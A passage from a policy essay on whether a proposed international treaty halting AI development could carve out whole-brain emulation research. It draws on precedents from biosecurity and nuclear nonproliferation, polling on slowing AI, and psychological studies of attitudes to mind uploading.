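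Scher lists several other measures that suit a licensed laboratory, including review of research plans before work begins and of papers before publication. A sensible combination would be licensed facilities for risky research, a fidelity test for any emulation that leaves the research stage, and a separate decision for each proposed edit. Licensed scientists would still keep the knowledge they gained from their research.

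### What biology and nuclear power suggest

Biologists have dealt with a similar problem by listing particular experiments. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, they agreed not to do some of the riskiest work with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. A 2012 American policy required extra review for seven kinds of experiment on fifteen pathogens and toxins. Such lists are easy to apply, because an inspector can check whether a laboratory has anthrax, but they don't cover dangers nobody foresaw. The coalition could write a similar list for emulation, with entries such as enlarging a copied cortex or training one on language.

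Reviewing work only after it is finished has gone badly, which is a good reason to review plans before experiments begin. By 2011 two teams had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked them to withhold the details, then changed its mind a few months later, and the papers appeared in full. Experts looking at the same results couldn't agree on whether they were too dangerous to publish. A paper on how the cortex learns would probably cause the same argument, with even less evidence about the harm.

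The line between permitted and prohibited work is much clearer for civil nuclear power. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5% uranium-235, while weapons usually need about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, but inspectors can measure the enrichment level. Emulation has no comparable number. An emulated mouse cortex has the same number of synapses, and may use the same number of FLOP, whether a doctor uses it to study epilepsy or a company trains it to write software.

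Even the line between peaceful and military nuclear work has failed. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and India called the explosion peaceful. Emulation researchers could likewise follow every rule for years and then use what they had built for prohibited AI development, though inspectors would at least know where the project was.

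Nuclear secrecy seems a poor model for neuroscience. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory, unless the government decides otherwise. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for restricting AI research. But few people design bombs, whereas scientists all over the world study how synapses change, many of them hoping to treat dementia. Making their discoveries secret by default would hinder a lot of medical research. It might also be unconstitutional in the United States. The government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979 but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates freedom of speech.

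### One project instead of a line

The update rules are the main reason to doubt that any line between the two kinds of research could work. Scher and colleagues take the human brain as evidence that much more efficient learning algorithms exist, because a person needs far less data than today's AI. An emulation that learns like a person would have to run those algorithms in some form, so its makers would have to work out a version of what the ban on AI research is supposed to keep undiscovered. A regulator can permit one use of an equation and forbid another, but once the equation is published, anyone with a small hidden cluster can try the forbidden use.

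The drafters haven't solved this problem. Scher's work on checking compliance leaves open which research to restrict, and in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, he acknowledges that benign AI activities are hard to distinguish from dangerous ones. The officials who drew the line would also face constant pressure. Scientists would ask them to loosen it, rival governments would accuse one another of exploiting it, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a small change was reasonable.

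This argument is convincing for research on how mammals learn, if AI developers could use the results, but it is much weaker for the rest of emulation research. People who build microscopes, stain tissue or trace axons learn little about the brain's algorithms. The coalition could leave that work almost entirely unrestricted and concentrate its controls on research into the brain's update rules. But emulation needs both kinds of work, so someone would still have to do the most sensitive research.

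The coalition could run a single emulation project and prohibit large-scale work on update rules and all human emulation everywhere else. Its inspectors would then only have to check whether an experiment was part of the project, rather than judge whether it was neuroscience or AI development. This arrangement would resemble the single monitored project for superintelligence that the treaty already envisages. Inside the project, researchers could test brain-like learning systems freely, while guards and auditors made sure that models and data didn't leave.

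The coalition would still need a boundary between the project and ordinary neuroscience, but it could be crude. For example, universities might be allowed to study synapses as they do now and to run any brain model with fewer than, say, a million neurons. That would permit a model of a fly's brain but not a mouse's, and inspectors can count neurons more easily than they can judge intentions. A thorough attempt to measure the update rules would cost around $100 million or more, so a university couldn't do it by accident. Many small studies might still produce the same knowledge, though more slowly.

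A single project would have its own drawbacks. With fewer independent teams, one wrong idea about which molecules matter could delay everyone for years. The United States and China could each block the project's budget, and one careless or disloyal employee could leak the whole field's work. Whoever ran the project would also control the first emulated people, and governments would have to agree on who should run it decades before anyone knew whether it would succeed.

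## What the public makes of mind uploading as a reason to pause AI

Governments would have to defend an emulation project to voters for decades. Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but people who worry about AI may find copying human minds into computers just as worrying.

### How many people want AI slowed

Some pollsters have asked Americans about the pace of AI, with results reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), an article by YouGov (2026), and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Others have asked what should happen next. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports answers about a pause, Balara's *Voters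 say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News question about caution and competition, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports whether people want AI slowed or stopped.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
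| Balara (Fox News) | Published December 2025; registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026; adults | Pace of AI | 63% too quick, 19% about right, 2% too slow, 16% not sure |
| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026; adults | Pace of AI | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
| CBS News | 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 adults | Slow AI down or stop it | A preference for slowing; very few want a complete stop |
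| Los Angeles Times (AP-NORC) | Published October 2026; adults | Pace of AI | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Three organisations got similar answers about pace, so that result is fairly reliable, but people can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a ban. The Future of Life Institute asked about something closer to a moratorium. But it campaigns for restrictions on AI, and a pause until AI is "proven safe" is easy to support because hardly anyone wants unsafe AI.

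In the same poll, 64% said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never exist. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said never and 34% would wait. For "expert-level" AI, 17% said never and 40% wanted a halt until it is safe, a total of 57%. That figure is a better guide than the 64% to how people might see the MIRI draft agreement, because the agreement would stop companies from training models far weaker than a superintelligence.

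The people CBS News surveyed did not want to stop AI altogether, because they hoped it would lead to medical breakthroughs and thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A verified global halt would address their concern about China but not their concern about missing out on medical breakthroughs.

Support crosses party lines, though perhaps less than it did. In a second poll, which YouGov ran for *The Economist* around the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By October, according to the Los Angeles Times, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about half of Republicans did. Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so the change may not be real. But Trump has opposed slowing AI, and some of his voters may be following him.

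In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. According to Transformer, the signers include five Nobel laureates, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the Pope's adviser on AI.

The statement bans superintelligence without specifying how it might be built, so if emulations became the first superintelligences, as some supporters of the plan hope, the public would apparently have to agree to them too. This condition wouldn't apply to a few emulated researchers working at human speed, because they wouldn't be superintelligent.

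### Who approves of uploading a mind

The best evidence on attitudes to uploading comes from a Finnish group led by Michael Laakasuo. For the 2018 paper *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues asked 952 people to judge a short story in which a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy what each neuron does onto a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated statements such as "The scientist should be punished for what he did" from 1 to 7.

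The four studies involved 268 Americans recruited online, 160 and then 221 visitors to a library in Espoo, and 303 Finnish students. In Espoo, the researchers randomly varied the story. It made no measurable difference whether the mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, or whether the scientist's heart stopped along with his brain. But only 40 to 55 people read each version, so the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

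Personal attitudes mattered more. In all four studies, people who valued moral purity, for example by considering chastity an important virtue, condemned the scientist more, and science fiction fans approved of him more. Each extra point on the seven-point purity scale went with about 0.25 points more disapproval among the Americans and about half that among the Finnish students. Religious Americans also condemned uploading more, but in Finland religion had no separate effect once the researchers accounted for moral attitudes.

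Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemn suicide approved of uploading more, and conclude that people see uploading as a way to extend life rather than as a kind of death. This would help supporters of emulation, but it is doubtful because the researchers describe higher scores on their suicide scale as meaning more acceptance of suicide, which would reverse the finding. The effect also disappeared when they controlled for moral attitudes. People who feared death approved of uploading somewhat more, but that effect weakened when the researchers controlled for disgust.

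Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) later surveyed 1,007 English speakers for *The dark path to eternal life*, to test whether uploading appeals to antisocial people. They had expected psychopathic people to approve of it, but found no such link. People who scored high on Machiavellianism, a liking for manipulating others, did approve more. The researchers think this supports a fear among AI safety researchers that selfish people would upload themselves first and use their new abilities to gain power. That seems to go well beyond the data, because approving of a scientist in a story is very different from volunteering to be scanned, let alone being chosen.

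*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) compared approval of mind uploading with beliefs about life after death, using answers from the same 1,007 people. Average approval was 4.58 among people who expected no afterlife, 4.21 among those who weren't sure and 3.91 among those who believed in one. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so even the believers were nearly neutral on average.

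About two-thirds of this sample were atheists or agnostics, which is far more than in the United States as a whole. If 80% of voters believed in an afterlife, 10% didn't and 10% were unsure, and each group felt as it did in the survey, average approval would be

0.8 × 3.91 + 0.1 × 4.58 + 0.1 × 4.21 ≈ 4.0,

or exactly neutral. This is a better result for uploading than one might expect.

The story probably makes the plan look more appealing than it would be in practice. The scientist in it acts alone, wakes up intact and requires nothing of anyone else. In a real project, technicians would cut up the volunteer's brain, the emulation might not run for years, and everyone else would have gone without more advanced AI for decades. Laakasuo's group also chose stories in which the original brain is always destroyed, to avoid the puzzle of two copies of one person, so their studies can't show how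 much approval would rise if the original survived.

The pollsters asked about AI, and Laakasuo's group asked about a fictional scientist, so none of these figures measures support for a pause whose purpose is emulation. A pollster could measure that support cheaply by asking 1,000 randomly chosen people about a pause until AI is proven safe, and another 1,000 about a pause until scientists can copy human minds. If support were around 64%, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about four percentage points, so a larger difference would be good evidence that the purpose affects support.

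### What a politician would have to defend

Because a detailed enough scan destroys the brain, a politician who supported emulation would have to say whose brain to scan. The obvious volunteers are people who are dying. In countries that allow assisted dying, doctors might preserve the brain immediately after a death the patient had chosen anyway. Even this could cause a scandal. In 2018 *MIT Technology Review* reported that Nectome, the brain-preservation company, was promoting an uploading service that was "100 percent fatal", and MIT ended its research collaboration with Nectome within weeks.

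Consent would be difficult too. A volunteer might agree because he expects to wake up in a computer, but nobody can tell him whether he would survive or only leave a copy behind. If he has a few weeks to live, he doesn't lose much by being wrong, and many people would probably see his decision as similar to donating organs. A healthy volunteer could lose decades of life, but the plan's supporters have a reason to prefer healthy volunteers. They want excellent researchers with undamaged brains, and many people near death have had strokes or dementia. The emulation can't consent before it exists, and if an early attempt produced a confused or suffering mind, someone would have to decide whether to switch it off.

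Most voters would also not be emulated themselves, because emulations would be so expensive that even a rich government could run only a few. The public would give up decades of AI progress, and possibly some cures, so that the government could copy a small group of chosen people at public expense.

Supporters could at least point out that such expensive emulations wouldn't take many jobs. That would appeal to many people, since about 8 in 10 Americans in the poll that the Los Angeles Times describes thought it very important for the government to protect workers. But the argument would hold only while emulations stayed expensive.

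Nearly the same share thought it very important to keep AI under human control. Supporters of the plan would reply that an emulation is human, but voters might not agree, especially if emulations thought much faster than ordinary people. In a Future of Life Institute survey, the highest-rated reasons for not developing advanced AI were extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. Emulations that could enforce a worldwide ban would also give people reason to worry about the concentration of power. A small, supervised team of emulations would be easier to defend, but voters would still want to know who supervised it.

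### Allies who might reject the goal

Some of the people who most want AI slowed down also oppose using technology to change human nature. Bannon signed the statement against superintelligence, and his programme *War Room* has had a transhumanism editor, Joe Allen. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. Allen's 2023 book *Dark Aeon* is subtitled *Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*.

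The Catholic Church objects on different grounds. In *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI published in January 2025, the Vatican criticises transhumanists for treating the body as an obstacle rather than part of who a person is, and holds that body and soul form an inseparable unity. That teaching seems to rule out uploading as a way to survive death, though perhaps not doctors' use of a computer model of a brain to study disease.

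Laakasuo and colleagues say that Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, condemned transhumanist technologies largely because they disgusted him. Their findings on purity suggest that many people without his philosophical training would react similarly.

Religious people don't all agree, however. The Mormon Transhumanist Association is one of the older groups that support uploading, and by 2018 both it and the Christian Transhumanist Association were reporting growing membership. Supporters of a pause who give no religious reasons are also divided. In one online exchange, a participant wanted people to accept their biological limits and largely stop developing new technology. Another replied that a halt to AI should leave plenty of room for research into extending life.

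### Medicine and the hope of a longer life

Research on the brain has much wider appeal than uploading does. Scientists could use better brain maps and models to study epilepsy or dementia, and the people CBS News surveyed already hope for medical breakthroughs from AI. A government could fund microscopes, tissue chemistry and mouse models as medical research without misleading anyone, because that work would be useful even if nobody emulated a person. Calling the project medical research would become misleading once it set out to emulate a healthy person, such as a mathematician.

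People who hope that AI will cure ageing in time to save them have a personal reason to oppose a pause. Bostrom modelled their situation in a paper published in February 2026. In his simplest case, a person has 40 years left without superintelligence and would live for about 1,400 years with one that worked as intended. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, rushing to build it increases that person's expected lifespan as long as

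(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below 97%. Bostrom was exploring the argument and has not said that he supports rushing.

Advocates of brain preservation think it offers such people an alternative. Doctors would preserve a dying person's brain with chemicals and cold, and store it until someone could revive the person, possibly as an emulation. Someone who expected this to work could accept waiting for safer AI.

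Bostrom's calculation gives a rough idea of how persuasive this would be. If preservation offers a chance c of the same long life, rushing is better only if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40 + 1,400c,

or p < 0.97 − c. In a survey that advocates carried out, doctors typically gave a well-preserved patient a 25% chance of ever being revived. That would lower the risk worth taking from 97% to 72%. To lower it to 10%, preservation would need an 87% chance of working. At present odds, then, preservation shouldn't change the mind of someone who cares only about their own lifespan, unless they already think AI is extremely dangerous. It might do more for people who also care about what happens to everyone else.

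Preservation would also help with the problem of volunteers. A trusted researcher could live out a normal life and leave permission for scientists to scan their brain decades later, so nobody would have to die early for the project. People who had signed up for preservation would have a personal interest in seeing emulation succeed.

### Whether to name the goal

Suppose that 64% of voters support a pause. If naming emulation as its purpose drove away a fraction l of those supporters and won over a fraction g of everyone else, total support would grow only if

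0.36g > 0.64l,

so g would have to be about 1.8 times l. A campaign that lost one supporter in ten would need to win over nearly one in five of the people who didn't already support a pause.

Laakasuo's studies suggest that making emulation the goal would attract mainly science fiction fans and perhaps people who fear death, while losing support mainly among people who value purity and, in the United States, religious people. Some of the groups likely to be lost, such as churches and populist conservatives, are well organised and can bring in voters whom AI researchers can't reach, particularly Republicans, whose support for slowing AI may already be weaker. Naming emulation as the main purpose would probably split the coalition, though nobody can say how badly without a poll.

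Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving emulation out of their treaty. That is honest enough for people who want a halt because AI is dangerous and would still want one if emulation proved impossible. But a government would be dishonest if it said the halt would end when AI was safe while planning to keep it until emulation worked, because voters would be accepting decades of restrictions for a reason they hadn't been told.

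Secrecy probably wouldn't last anyway. MIRI's notes on emulation have been public since January 2024, and a laboratory that wanted to emulate a human would need an exemption from the treaty. If the purpose came out only then, opponents could say supporters of the halt had blocked other people's cures so that they could upload themselves. This would be unfair to most of the coalition, but true enough to do a lot of damage.

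Supporters would do better to campaign for the halt on safety grounds, say openly that some of them hope to use the time for emulation, and promise a separate public vote before anyone emulates a human. Religious groups could then support the halt and still campaign against emulation. They might win that vote, in which case the halt would have to end some other way.
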